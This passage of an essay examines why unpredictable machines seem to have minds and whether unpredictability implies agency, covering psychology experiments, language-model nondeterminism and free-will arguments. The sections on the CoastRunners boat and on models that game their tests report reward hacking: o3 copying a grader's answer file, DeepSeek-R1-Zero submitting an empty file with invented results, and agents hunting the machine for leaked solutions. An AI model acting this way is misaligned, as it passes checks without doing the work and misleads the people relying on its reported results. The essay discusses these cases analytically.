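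Nobody checked whether these people's predictions were better. Waytz asks whether someone who anthropomorphises a chess computer is more likely to beat it, but leaves the question open. Agent language about share prices led students to expect a trend to continue when past prices gave them almost no reason to, which suggests that the confidence can be misleading.

*The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* points out that the influence may therefore run in both directions. An unpredictable gadget prompts people to imagine that it has a mind, and imagining this makes the gadget seem more predictable.

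Other researchers have found similar effects. In one experiment, people who expected to interact with an unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it more than people who expected a predictable one. In another, people watched a video of two dogs and rated the one that moved less predictably as more humanlike. Viewers with a strong general desire for control rated both dogs as more humanlike.

All these results are differences between averages. Someone can rate an erratic gadget above a reliable one and still place both near the bottom of the scale, so the experiments do not show that most people seriously believe gadgets can think.

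### Unpredictable, uncontrolled or unwelcome?

A computer crash is unpredictable, unwelcome and outside the owner's control. Any of these features might make people look for a mind in the computer, and few experiments separate their effects.

Barrett and Johnson (2003), in *The role of control in attributing intentional agency to inanimate objects*, studied how people described marbles moved by an electromagnet. People who did not control the magnet were significantly more likely to speak of the marbles as having intentions than people who operated it themselves, who rarely did.

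Waytz attributes the result to prediction, because the people at the controls knew what the marbles would do next. But they also knew why the marbles were moving. An experimenter could test which mattered by having a third group watch someone else work the magnet in a random order. This group would know the cause of the movements but couldn't predict them. If they talked about intentions as little as the people at the controls did, knowing the cause would be enough to explain the original result.

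Bad outcomes also seem to lead people to see minds, independently of unpredictability. In experiments from 2009, people played games for money with a partner that might have been a person or a computer. They were more likely to infer an intentional partner when they lost money or received an unfair share. Waytz argues that people look harder for explanations of bad outcomes than of good ones. People may also want someone to blame.

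According to Harris (2020), an owner who blames a malfunction on the machine's mind gains an explanation for the fault and a way to guess what the machine will do next, and both restore a sense of control. On this account, a car that never starts could still provoke anger and pleading because it fails to do what its owner expects a car to do, even though its behaviour is perfectly predictable.

Loss of control also makes people see patterns that have nothing to do with minds. In experiments, people who received random feedback on a task, or recalled a time when they lacked control, were more likely to see objects in pictures of fuzzy dots and stable patterns in the stock market. Anthropomorphism may be one result of a more general search for order.

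### Robots that move out of step

One experiment with a real robot found almost no effect. Heijnen, de Kleijn and Hommel (2019), in *The Impact of Human–Robot Synchronization on Anthropomorphization*, had 53 people make head movements opposite a robot in two sessions. In one session the person and the robot moved in step, and in the other they avoided copying each other. About half the participants led the movements, and the robot led for the rest.

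There were two competing predictions. A robot that moves independently is less predictable, so it might seem more like a creature with intentions. A robot that moves in step with the person opposite it resembles that person, which might also make it seem more human.

The researchers used questionnaires to ask participants whether the robot could have intentions and similar mental states. They also used two indirect measures: how much money people chose to share with the robot, and a reaction-time task meant to show how far people treated it as a partner. Moving in or out of step with the robot did not affect the questionnaire answers, the amount shared, or the main result of the reaction-time task. The only effect was that, when the robot had led, people responded more slowly after moving out of step with it.

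This experiment is a limited test of unpredictability because the robot's predictability differed between sessions only for the people who led, roughly half of a small sample. When the robot led, its movements were random in both sessions, and only the person's response changed. The two predicted effects could also have cancelled each other out. Heijnen and colleagues conclude that either their design was unsuitable or moving in step does not affect anthropomorphism.

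They also cite an experiment that varied only what people believed about a robot. The reaction-time effect was larger when the researchers described the robot as programmed in a "biologically inspired, autonomous way" than when they called it "purely deterministic". Participants may have taken "deterministic" to mean simple or rigid, though a deterministic machine can be very hard to predict, as Rule 30 is.

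A study with iCub, a humanoid robot, has replicated better. After a shared activity with the robot, people in Italy became more inclined to explain its behaviour by its beliefs and desires if it had behaved in a humanlike way, but not if it had behaved like a machine. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* reports the same pattern in Singapore. But humanlike and machine-like behaviour can differ in many ways besides predictability, so these results do not show that unpredictability caused the effect.

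Two studies from 2025 looked at other influences. *It was Tragic* compared a robot's specially designed switch-off movement with an undesigned one. Most people who saw the undesigned version described it with words such as "dead", "dying" or "lifeless". *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* found that people described robots in more human terms when the robots looked more human. However, they often described even the least humanlike robot in mental terms.

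That last finding conflicts with earlier research in which people attributed minds to robots only if the robots looked human enough. The 2025 paper suggests that the difference may come from how the studies measured this. People may use mental language spontaneously, yet hesitate when asked outright in a questionnaire whether a robot has a mind. If so, how researchers measure the effect of unpredictability also matters.

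People can also see a mind in a machine that behaves predictably, if it has a name and a voice. In an experiment described by Chicago Booth, people in a driving simulator either drove themselves, rode in a silent self-driving car, or rode in a self-driving car called Iris. Iris had a woman's voice and announced its actions, such as slowing down because another car had entered the lane. Its riders rated it as more intelligent and trustworthy than the other two groups rated their cars.

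### Order as a sign of a mind

In *Mentalizing Objects*, the philosopher David Rose (2021) argues that the most basic sign of agency is that events seem ordered or non-random, which is almost the opposite of the unpredictability account. In his view, people think only agents can produce order, and since they see order nearly everywhere, they tend to see purpose throughout nature.

Some of Rose's evidence comes from asking people whether an object survives a change. In one experiment, people considered a cloud forest in which sulphur dioxide had replaced much of the water. They were more likely to say it was still the same forest if it continued to support the local habitat. They were thinking about its purpose even though nobody had made it for one. This supports Rose's view that people readily see purposes in nature, but the experiment did not compare orderly and erratic behaviour.

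The two accounts are compatible if people respond to unexpected behaviour that seems somewhat organised. The film of the triangles fits, because its movements are hard to explain as mechanics but easy to explain as a chase or a fight. So does a computer that crashes just before an important presentation. A gadget that behaved with no pattern might just seem broken. Experiments that compare only "predictable" with "unpredictable" machines cannot show whether people respond to unpredictability alone or also to apparent organisation, because participants may imagine a reason behind the unpredictable behaviour.

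### A missed predator costs more than a false alarm

Many researchers think evolution made people quick to see agents. Stewart Guthrie, an anthropologist of religion, has argued that natural selection strongly favoured the ability to detect other agents, and that people overestimate how much of the world is alive or humanlike. The usual explanation is that failing to notice a predator is far more dangerous than mistaking something harmless for one.

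Suppose a rustle in the grass is a predator with probability p. Running away costs F, whatever made the noise, and staying costs M if it was a predator and nothing otherwise. On average, running is better when

p × M > F, or p > F/M.

If an animal loses 1,000 times as much by staying when a predator is there (M) as it does by running (F), it does better to run whenever the chance of a predator is above 0.1%. Suppose the chance is 1%. Over 100 rustles, an animal that always runs loses 100F, while one that always stays loses 1,000F on average. Running is better even though, on average, 99 of the 100 alarms are false.

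Some evidence indicates that people see purposes readily and from an early age. Infants of 12 months appear to infer goals from the movements of simple shapes. Young children and people with Alzheimer's disease tend to say that rocks and the sun exist for a purpose, and healthy adults accept such explanations more often when they have to think about something else. This suggests that setting the idea of purpose aside may take effort.

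Critics reply that anthropomorphism is not a default and that something has to trigger it. Waytz and colleagues point out that it varies widely between individuals and between situations. The evolutionary account could still be right, because evolution could have produced a response to particular cues. But an explanation has to specify those cues, which is hard because a frozen laptop has little in common with a predator in the grass.

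Waytz and colleagues studied three women with damage to the basolateral amygdala, part of a brain structure involved in emotion and attention. The women anthropomorphised living and animate things normally, but anthropomorphised inanimate things less than other people did. The researchers conclude that people can anthropomorphise in response to social cues, such as a face or lifelike movement, or because of what they know about an object. An evolved predator alarm would explain the response to cues more naturally than it would explain why people see a mind in a laptop, though a study of three people can't settle the matter.

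Weighing the consequences of a mistake also shows how an animal should act, but not what it should believe. An animal can run from a rustle that is 99% likely to be the wind without believing a predator is there. The account explains why people form the belief only if we also assume that evolution produced caution by making the danger seem real.

### How much the impression is worth

If the predator account is right, people should distrust their impression of agency in doubtful cases, because evolution would have favoured a tendency that was usually wrong. The experiments give a more direct reason. Paying people to predict a robot made it seem more humanlike without changing the robot. Lonelier people gave an alarm clock more human traits, though the clock was the same for everyone. In the video of the two dogs, viewers rated the unpredictable dog higher, although there is no reason to think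 the predictable one had less of a mind.

These experiments measured how people react to unpredictable behaviour, not whether agents are more likely than non-agents to produce it. They help explain why unpredictable things can seem so strongly to have minds, but the strength of that impression adds little evidence that they do.

This does not show that the conclusion is false in any particular case. The same habit leads people to attribute minds to other people, and they are right to do so. Treating something as an agent can also help people predict what it will do. For example, a person playing against a chess program can better predict its moves by assuming that it wants to protect its king. *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?* notes that such predictions can succeed whether or not a machine really has intentions, and that people can drop the approach when another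 explanation works better.

People who attribute goals to a robot expect it to behave rationally and consistently, according to *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*. So although unpredictability may prompt someone to imagine a mind, imagining one is useful only if it makes the behaviour easier to predict. Someone who suspects that their laptop crashes on purpose before important meetings could record every crash for a few months. If the laptop crashes just as often on idle afternoons, the supposed motive doesn't help predict the crashes. If the crashes do cluster before meetings, the owner should still check whether the laptop is running the most programs at those times.

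## Language models: what surprising output shows

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models, and their output often surprises both their users and their developers. Some people take these surprises as a sign that a model is more than a machine. A century before the first electronic computers, people were already arguing about whether a machine can do anything of its own.

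### Lovelace, Turing and the surprising machine

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do only what people know how to order it to do.

Lovelace's objection was about where the ideas came from, not whether people would always know the engine's answers in advance. She pointed out in her notes that the engine could solve a problem nobody had ever worked out, as long as someone knew the steps. An unforeseen number from the engine would therefore not have answered her objection.

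In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replied to the objection that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He wrote that machines frequently surprised him, largely because he had calculated too little or too carelessly to know what to expect. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to predict its outputs for new numbers by studying its earlier ones.

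These examples refute the claim that machines cannot surprise anyone, but in both, the surprise comes from something the observer lacks. Turing had not finished the calculation, and the people studying the replies did not have the program. Turing expected his critic to credit the surprise to a creative act in Turing's mind, not to the machine. He answered that finding something surprising takes the same mental act whether it comes from "a man, a book, a machine or anything else". This puts machines on a level with people, but also with books, which can surprise readers without being agents.

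In his 1951 BBC talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing was inclined to say that a machine had "originated something" if its program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated. He argued that people who give a machine orders need not understand what will follow from them, any more than a gardener needs to understand how a seed germinates.

Turing did not think that every surprise counted. Connecting a computer to a roulette wheel or a piece of radium could make it behave as if it had free will, but would not solve the problem of programming it to think. Even a system that produces interesting surprises may have no aims. Rule 30 has none, yet its one-line rule produces an intricate pattern that is hard to foresee, so by Turing's standard it arguably originates something.

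### Drawing the next word at random

Surprising output from a language model has at least four sources: random sampling, small differences in arithmetic, training that produces behavior nobody specified line by line, and mistaken expectations about what the model has learned.

Random sampling is deliberate. A model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well that token would continue the text so far. A program converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The conversion depends on a setting called the temperature, T. If sᵢ is the score of token i, then

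probability of token i = e^(sᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(sⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the three exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the best token has a probability of 7.39/11.11, or about 67%. Other temperatures give different probabilities:

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
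|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(Some rows do not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.) As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 100%, so software treats a temperature of zero as meaning that it should always choose that token.

Even a little randomness makes a long reply hard to predict. If the most likely token had a 95% chance of being chosen at every step, only about 0.6% of 100-token replies would consist entirely of most likely tokens. Each chosen token also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so one unlikely word near the beginning can change the rest of the reply.

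The random draws usually come from a pseudorandom number generator, as they do in the casino's card shuffler, so someone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can in principle reproduce the reply exactly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets users set a seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable even at temperatures above zero. The repeatable mode ran about 34% slower on average.

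### Different answers at temperature zero

Language models often give different answers to the same question even at a temperature of zero, where there are no random draws. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding and to the number of other people using the service.

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with the 1,000, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

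A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. To save time, the software divides its sums differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the order of addition and shifts the scores very slightly. This rarely matters, but if two tokens have almost the same score, the shift can change which one ranks first, and the model then continues from a different token.

To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It produced 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of addition the same regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a separate speed test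 with a smaller model, this change increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

A server that receives an identical set of requests gives identical replies. Many engineers had blamed the variation on parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this plays no part when a model generates text in the usual way. The variation looks random to a user because the user cannot see everyone else's requests, so it is a case of incomplete measurement.

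### Training that nobody writes line by line

Sampling and rounding explain why one question can get several answers. They do not explain why a model sometimes does something unexpected every time.

Developers of a language model choose the network's design, the training examples and a measure of success. A training program then adjusts billions of numbers in the model to improve its results, so nobody writes the rules the model follows. Developers can inspect all of these numbers, but often the only reliable way to find out what the model will do in a new situation is to run it.

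In this respect the developers resemble someone forecasting Rule 30, although nobody has proved that either case lacks a shortcut. They can still make rough forecasts, such as being confident that a chatbot will answer a question asked in French mostly in French, without knowing which words it will use.

Users also tend to judge a model by what they know of people. Someone who can solve one kind of problem can usually solve similar ones, but the Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that current AI does excellently on some problems and fails surprisingly on others that look much the same. A user who has just watched a model solve a hard problem therefore has a poor basis for predicting how it will do on one that looks easier. If it fails, the user is surprised because their assumptions about the system were wrong.

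Ordinary text prediction can also look bizarre to someone who does not know what the model learned to do. In ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026), Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss describe what may happen if someone puts a question to a "raw" language model, one that has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. It might answer, or it might continue the question as dialogue from a crime novel in which an evil twin murders the speaker. The second response would startle a person who expected an answer more than one who knew that the model had learned to continue all sorts of text, including crime novels.

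### "A real and mysterious creature"

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, drew a much stronger conclusion from unpredictability in an October 2025 talk, calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls being frightened as a child by shapes in a dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when the light came on. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find true creatures.

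Clark gave several reasons. Developers set up the right starting conditions, and a system grows that they could not have designed themselves. Newer systems showed more signs of situational awareness, sometimes acting as if they knew they were AI tools. AI was also beginning to write parts of the software used to build its successors. Clark still called himself an optimist about the technology and about people's ability to make it work for them. He urged the public to demand that companies publish data on problems such as job losses and misbehaving systems.

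An audience member asked Clark whether it mattered to him if AI systems were truly self-aware. In a preamble to the published talk, he answers that this is "not load-bearing at all". Whether the behaviour comes from self-awareness or an odd kind of role play, he is frightened because something very complex is happening inside the system that nobody can fully explain or predict. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, Ingram similarly reads the talk as a warning about relying on systems that even their developers do not understand.

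That argument gives good grounds for concern, but it does not support the word "creature". Clark's contrast leaves out the many machines that are hard to predict, such as card shufflers and Rule 30. The talk also contains stronger language than the preamble. Clark says of the pile of clothes, "I am sure it is coming to life", and describes the latest systems as increasingly self-aware. Listeners could reasonably have thought he was making a claim about the systems' inner lives.

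The writer Alberto Romero replied within days in *On the Psychology of AI People* (2025), arguing that statements like Clark's could be marketing, correct because people inside the companies know more than the public, or sincere but mistaken. He accepts that marketing plays some part but considers it unserious to treat it as the main explanation. To explain how the statements could be sincere but mistaken, he looks to the psychology of people who work at AI companies, which he thinks outsiders may be better placed to judge.

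Technical expertise does not necessarily stop people from seeing minds where there are none. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) describe anthropomorphism as an automatic response that even people with advanced technical expertise have. They examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common, and increasingly so, in work on language models. But researchers can use these terms as shorthand without believing them, so word counts do not measure how many experts have been misled.

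A year after Clark's talk, the journalist David Farrier objected to similar language in the alarming news coverage that followed a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic. In *Please Stop It*, Farrier (2026) complains that anyone reading the coverage could think that lines of code were "springing to sentience", and criticises a columnist for describing AI agents as curious and eager to succeed. The full headline adds that AI is not alive, which is right under the working definition of life, since a language model has no chemistry to maintain. But something can have agency without being alive, as a chess program does under the working definition of agency. Farrier still says that people should be wary of AI "for the right reasons".

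Popular stories can also make a model seem more independent than it was. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has often told one in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a human online and claimed to have poor eyesight. Amanda Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading" in *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) and argues that such stories reveal more about people than about language models. Readers need to know what the researchers asked for and what help they gave to judge what a surprising result shows about a model.

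### Caution without a creature

People can have good reason to be careful with an unpredictable system whether or not it has aims. In 1988 a graduate student released a self-copying program that spread much further than he intended and disabled a large part of the early internet.

In *Anthropic's AI Psychosis Is Covering Up a Gambling Problem* (2026), Joanna Bryson cites that incident as a warning about spreading AI software carelessly online. Bryson, who has long written about AI ethics, is also among the harshest critics of treating models as more than products. She accuses Anthropic of believing, or claiming to believe, that its models deserve moral consideration, so that the company can own them without being responsible for what they do.

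This overstates Anthropic's published position, which is that the company is unsure whether its model Claude has interests that matter morally. The accusation also doesn't establish a motive, but the point about responsibility doesn't depend on one. If a company could escape blame by showing that its product was unpredictable, it would have less reason to make the product safe.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, maintains in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that AIs have no feelings and no "innate preferences or underlying motivations". Yet he calls controlling something more capable than all of humanity an "immense challenge", and thinks it would be harder still if developers trained AI to believe that it might be conscious. Clark and Suleyman describe AI in opposite terms, but both think that people should worry about controlling it.

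Unpredictable output does not prove that a language model is autonomous. Autonomy is the degree to which a system's behaviour is governed from within, and the operator controls much of a language model's unpredictability. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes the output far less predictable without changing any of the model's weights. If unpredictability measured autonomy, the operator could make the model more autonomous by raising the temperature, then remove that autonomy by fixing the random seed.

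Unpredictability that comes from training is harder to dismiss in this way, because it depends on what is inside the model. But the replies of Turing's number program also depended on what was inside it, and they were just as mysterious to anyone who had not seen the code. To find out whether a model is pursuing a goal, people have to look at what its unexpected actions achieve.

### The boat that never finished the race

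In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. Human players understand that the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a program that scored well would also race well.

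OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which Clark wrote with Dario Amodei, describes how the program found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course. The program scored about 20% more on average than human players did, without needing to finish the course.

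A chatbot describing a train journey might write that the conductor was made of salt. If this came from an unlikely random draw, it would probably not appear if someone ran the model again with a different seed. The next sentence might ignore the salt or make up a story around it, but nothing would depend on the conductor being made of salt.

The boat's choice of lagoon, its circling and its timing make little sense as an attempt to win a race, but they all helped it collect points. This consistent pursuit of a score is the evidence of agency. The surprise came from the researchers' assumption about what the score would reward, and someone who had noticed the lagoon and its targets might have predicted the circling.

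The boat is a fairly weak example of agency. Most of the adjustment happened during training, when the method strengthened whatever happened to work. The boat also adjusts somewhat by matching its timing to the targets, but the report does not describe a test in which researchers moved the targets to see whether it would follow. More formal tests of goal-directedness would include such changes.

In the 2025 talk, Clark claimed there is no difference between this boat and a language model trained to earn a reward for being helpful. Both can learn to pursue a measure that only roughly matches what people want. But today's language models can also read instructions, write programs and try another method when one fails, so it is much easier to test whether they are pursuing an outcome.

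### Models that game their tests

Developers call a language model an agent when a surrounding program lets it use tools. The program gives the model a task, and the model replies with an action, such as opening a file or running code. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. Each new action can depend on earlier results, so the agent can change course partway through a task.

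In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 such models, released in 2024 and 2025, on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts. One task was to search a large log file for entries that matched certain conditions, which takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 instead looked through the task folder, found a file of answers meant for the grading program and copied them in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a small prediction program. It read the code that checked submissions, found that the check never ran the program, and submitted an empty file along with invented results.

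Like the boat's laps, these actions fit together because they lead to a passing grade. In a test where o3 could not reach the answer file, it solved the log task honestly, reaching the same outcome by a different route. The working definition of agency requires this kind of adjustment, and a random odd sentence does not show it.

The rate of gaming ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A sister model with the same design and early training as R1-Zero, but without its heavy use of reinforcement learning, gamed only 0.6% of its tasks. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages gaming, but does not prove it, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. In 72% of the episodes, the model's written reasoning explicitly justified the gaming. R1-Zero, for example, described its empty file as a way to produce a valid submission in the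 time available. This fits the idea that the model was pursuing the grade, though a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its behaviour.

Never gaming its tasks doesn't make a model any less of an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had to work towards an outcome and respond to what it found along the way. Nobody was surprised because it did this in the way the person setting the task intended.

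*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) studied newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, on 20 difficult problems from three large software projects. The test environment contained no answers. The models typically began by trying to solve the problem honestly. When they got stuck, nearly all of them sometimes looked for an existing solution, first in the project's records and then more widely on the computer. They seldom did this on easier problems.

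Gui calls the behaviour "a learned shortcut" and "not a sign of intelligence", and suggests that models acquired it in training environments where answers had leaked. This is plausible, but the study did not examine the training. A learned shortcut is also compatible with agency, because an animal can learn a habit and use it to get food. A better reason to doubt agency is that different models searched in similar ways, which may mean they were following a familiar routine rather than working out what to try next. Still, the models turned to the routine mainly when honest work had failed, so their behaviour at least responded to how the task was going.

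In *These Things Are Computers. Stop Talking About Them Like They're Human*, the literary scholar Leif Weatherby (2026) objects to calling any of this cheating, arguing that such words come from a misleading view of AI and feed public panic. "Cheating" does suggest that a model understands a rule and breaks it dishonestly, which these experiments do not establish. But a system that repeatedly takes actions that raise its score, and changes them when they stop working, meets the working definition of agency whether or not its behavior is called cheating.

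This difference affects which precautions are useful. If a model inserts a harmful line in one reply out of 10,000 purely by chance, an operator can estimate the rate by testing and expect roughly the same in use. If a model takes whatever unguarded route leads to a high score, the rate will depend on which routes are open, and tests in one setting may not predict the rate in another. But an operator who knows what the model is pursuing can find and close those routes. In Thaman's study, simple changes of this kind cut gaming by about 88% without reducing the number of tasks the models solved.

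### What the agents get done

Gaming is a small part of what AI agents do, and their other work is enough to show that they act as agents. Current models pursue outcomes over long tasks and adjust as they go. Programmers give them problems that involve an entire software project, and the agents inspect the code, change it, run it and correct their mistakes. The agents that spent 34 days improving an entry to the Virtual Cell Challenge worked in a similar way.

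*SpecBench* (2026) tested coding agents on 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an operating-system kernel, the core software that runs a computer. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The agents did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features in realistic ways, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the amount of code. *SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of gaming the tests. Some of it may instead be ordinary error, since large programs have more parts that can fail to work together. Whatever the cause, an agent that builds thousands of lines of working code to meet a specification is acting towards an outcome.

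In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that people should go further and treat these systems as human-like. Goedecke thinks this is a much better way to predict their behaviour, because they learned from human writing and their developers then trained them to have a personality. The approach could mislead wherever a model's abilities differ from a person's, as they often do. If Goedecke is right, people have reason to describe AI agents in human terms because doing so makes the agents less surprising.

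## Does agency require unpredictability?

A thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room falls below 19°C is easy to predict, and under a generous definition it is an agent. A male house fly's pursuit of a female is fairly predictable too. So we can forecast what some agents will do. People who think agency requires unpredictability usually make a narrower claim, such as that agents cannot always foresee their own decisions, or that no outsider could answer every question about an agent's future, even with complete information.

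Much of the debate is about free will, roughly the kind of control over choices that makes a person responsible for them. Free will demands more than agency, since even if a thermostat counts as an agent, nobody holds it responsible for what it does. So even if free will requires unpredictability, agency in general may not. If a person could be both free and predictable, however, then neither free will nor agency would require unpredictability.

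### Wolfram on the appearance of freedom

Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), asks how human decisions can seem free of laws in a universe that follows them. His answer is computational irreducibility, which means that there is no real shortcut to working out what a system will do. Each nerve cell probably follows definite rules, but if the brain's overall computation is irreducible, no one can work out a person's decisions from a simpler law, so the decisions will seem lawless. Wolfram calls this "the ultimate origin of the apparent freedom of human will". This apparent freedom needs no outside source of randomness, and he thinks the same effect makes some cellular automata look as if they decide what to do.

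This explains why people seem free but doesn't show that they are. According to Krumm and Müller's *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (2021), Selmer Bringsjord made this objection and added that Wolfram never says our decisions are in fact free.

Wolfram writes that, in practice, people judge a system to be free mainly because they cannot readily predict its behaviour. They dismiss the simple responses of lower animals as reflexes but regard more complex behaviour as free. He argues that if we could predict a system's behaviour, this would show that something definite determines it, so it could not be free.

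Wolfram's claim fits the experiments with gadgets and robots as a description of how people judge, but as an argument it conflicts with the rest of his account. He holds that definite rules determine irreducible behaviour as completely as they determine a reflex, and that the only difference is how much work it takes to predict. If following fixed rules makes a brain unfree, then Wolfram's irreducible brain is unfree too. Otherwise, a successful prediction cannot show that a brain is unfree merely by revealing its rules.

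Some of the unpredictability that Wolfram describes has a simpler source, incomplete measurement. He notes that memories influence a train of thought, so the same input may not produce the same thoughts twice. An observer who does not know the memories would have trouble predicting the thoughts even if there were plenty of shortcuts for computing what the brain will do.

### Deciding can be the quickest way to find out

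Unlike Wolfram, who has only a suspicion, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) offers a proof in *A Turing test for free will*. Lloyd treats a decider as a program that receives a question and answers yes or no. Each decider has a time limit, and if it doesn't answer in time, its answer counts as a no. The proof shows that no general method can predict every such decision within that limit.

Imagine a numbered list of all the deciders that work within the limit, and a numbered list of questions. The first few answers might be these:

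| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Decider 2 | No | No | Yes |
| Decider 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contrary decider | No | Yes | No |

The contrary decider predicts decider 1's answer to question 1 and gives the opposite answer. It does the same with decider 2 and question 2, and so on. It therefore differs from every decider on the list on at least one question, so it is not on the list. Since the list includes every decider that works within the limit, the contrary decider must sometimes take longer. It does almost nothing except predict an answer and reverse it, so the prediction itself must sometimes take longer than the limit.

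The halting problem gives a stronger result when the decider has no time limit. No algorithm can determine, for every decider and every question, whether the decider will ever reach an answer.

Lloyd argues that people feel free because deciders, even in a deterministic world, cannot in general know what they will decide without going through a process at least as long as the decision itself. He leaves open whether the feeling is correct. Readers can take his proof as support for a central feature of free will or as an explanation of the illusion of it, depending on whether they believe free will is possible in a deterministic world.

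The proof applies to general methods and to some decisions, so many particular decisions remain easy to foresee. Lloyd gives the example of his regular lunches with his wife at a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time and feel that anything was possible, but he always ordered the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

The proof rules out only the ability to predict every decision, which Lloyd forgets when he proposes a test for whether someone is likely to believe that they have free will. The test asks whether you make decisions, whether you do so by a kind of reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether you can at least partly model your own behaviour, and whether you can predict your own decisions. He writes that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. But someone who has ordered the same lunch for years can truthfully say that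 they can predict their next order.

A thermostat fails Lloyd's test because it is too simple to model itself, and a more capable system can predict its behavior completely. Lloyd thinks a computer's operating system might pass, since it allocates memory to its own operations and has to run its algorithms to determine their results. His argument therefore ties unpredictability to a powerful kind of reasoning, and simpler agents can lack both.

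### Uncertainty that probabilities do not capture

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets a higher standard. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he asks whether the laws of physics allow a machine that could learn enough about a person, without destroying them, to give accurate probabilities for everything they might do. If such a machine existed, he would find it hard to see why anyone should still call that person free.

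By this standard, ordinary randomness does not make anyone free. Physicists cannot predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but they can calculate the exact probabilities, and nobody thinks the atom has free will. Aaronson also imagines a robot that gets its random numbers from radioactive decay. If someone replaced this source with a pseudorandom program, it would be strange to say the robot had lost its freedom.

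Aaronson thinks freedom requires Knightian uncertainty (named after the economist Frank Knight), which is uncertainty without agreed probabilities. For example, people don't agree on the chance that humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation within 500 years, whereas almost everyone would give a 50% chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones share index will be even three weeks from now.

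Most Knightian uncertainty probably reflects ignorance that further research could reduce. Aaronson finds only one fundamental source of such uncertainty in current physics, the exact quantum state of the early universe. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state perfectly, so some microscopic details might stay unknowable until the brain amplifies them into a decision. He presents this as a possibility to investigate and, at most, a necessary condition for free will.

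Storms also amplify tiny differences, but Aaronson argues that their unpredictability is probably of the ordinary kind. A supercomputer with the best measurements physics allows might calculate a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year, and one extra butterfly would hardly change that figure. In a brain, by contrast, a small change that makes one neuron fire could alter the rest of a person's life. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that brains depend on unknowable quantum details like this.

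Aaronson considers another objection more serious. In it, a deterministic AI program corresponds with people so well that they take it for a human. When it cannot choose between two almost equal options, it breaks the tie using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If the gerbil's movements involve Knightian uncertainty, the combined system is both intelligent and unpredictable in the right way. Disconnecting the gerbil would then take away the program's capacity for freedom, which seems absurd.

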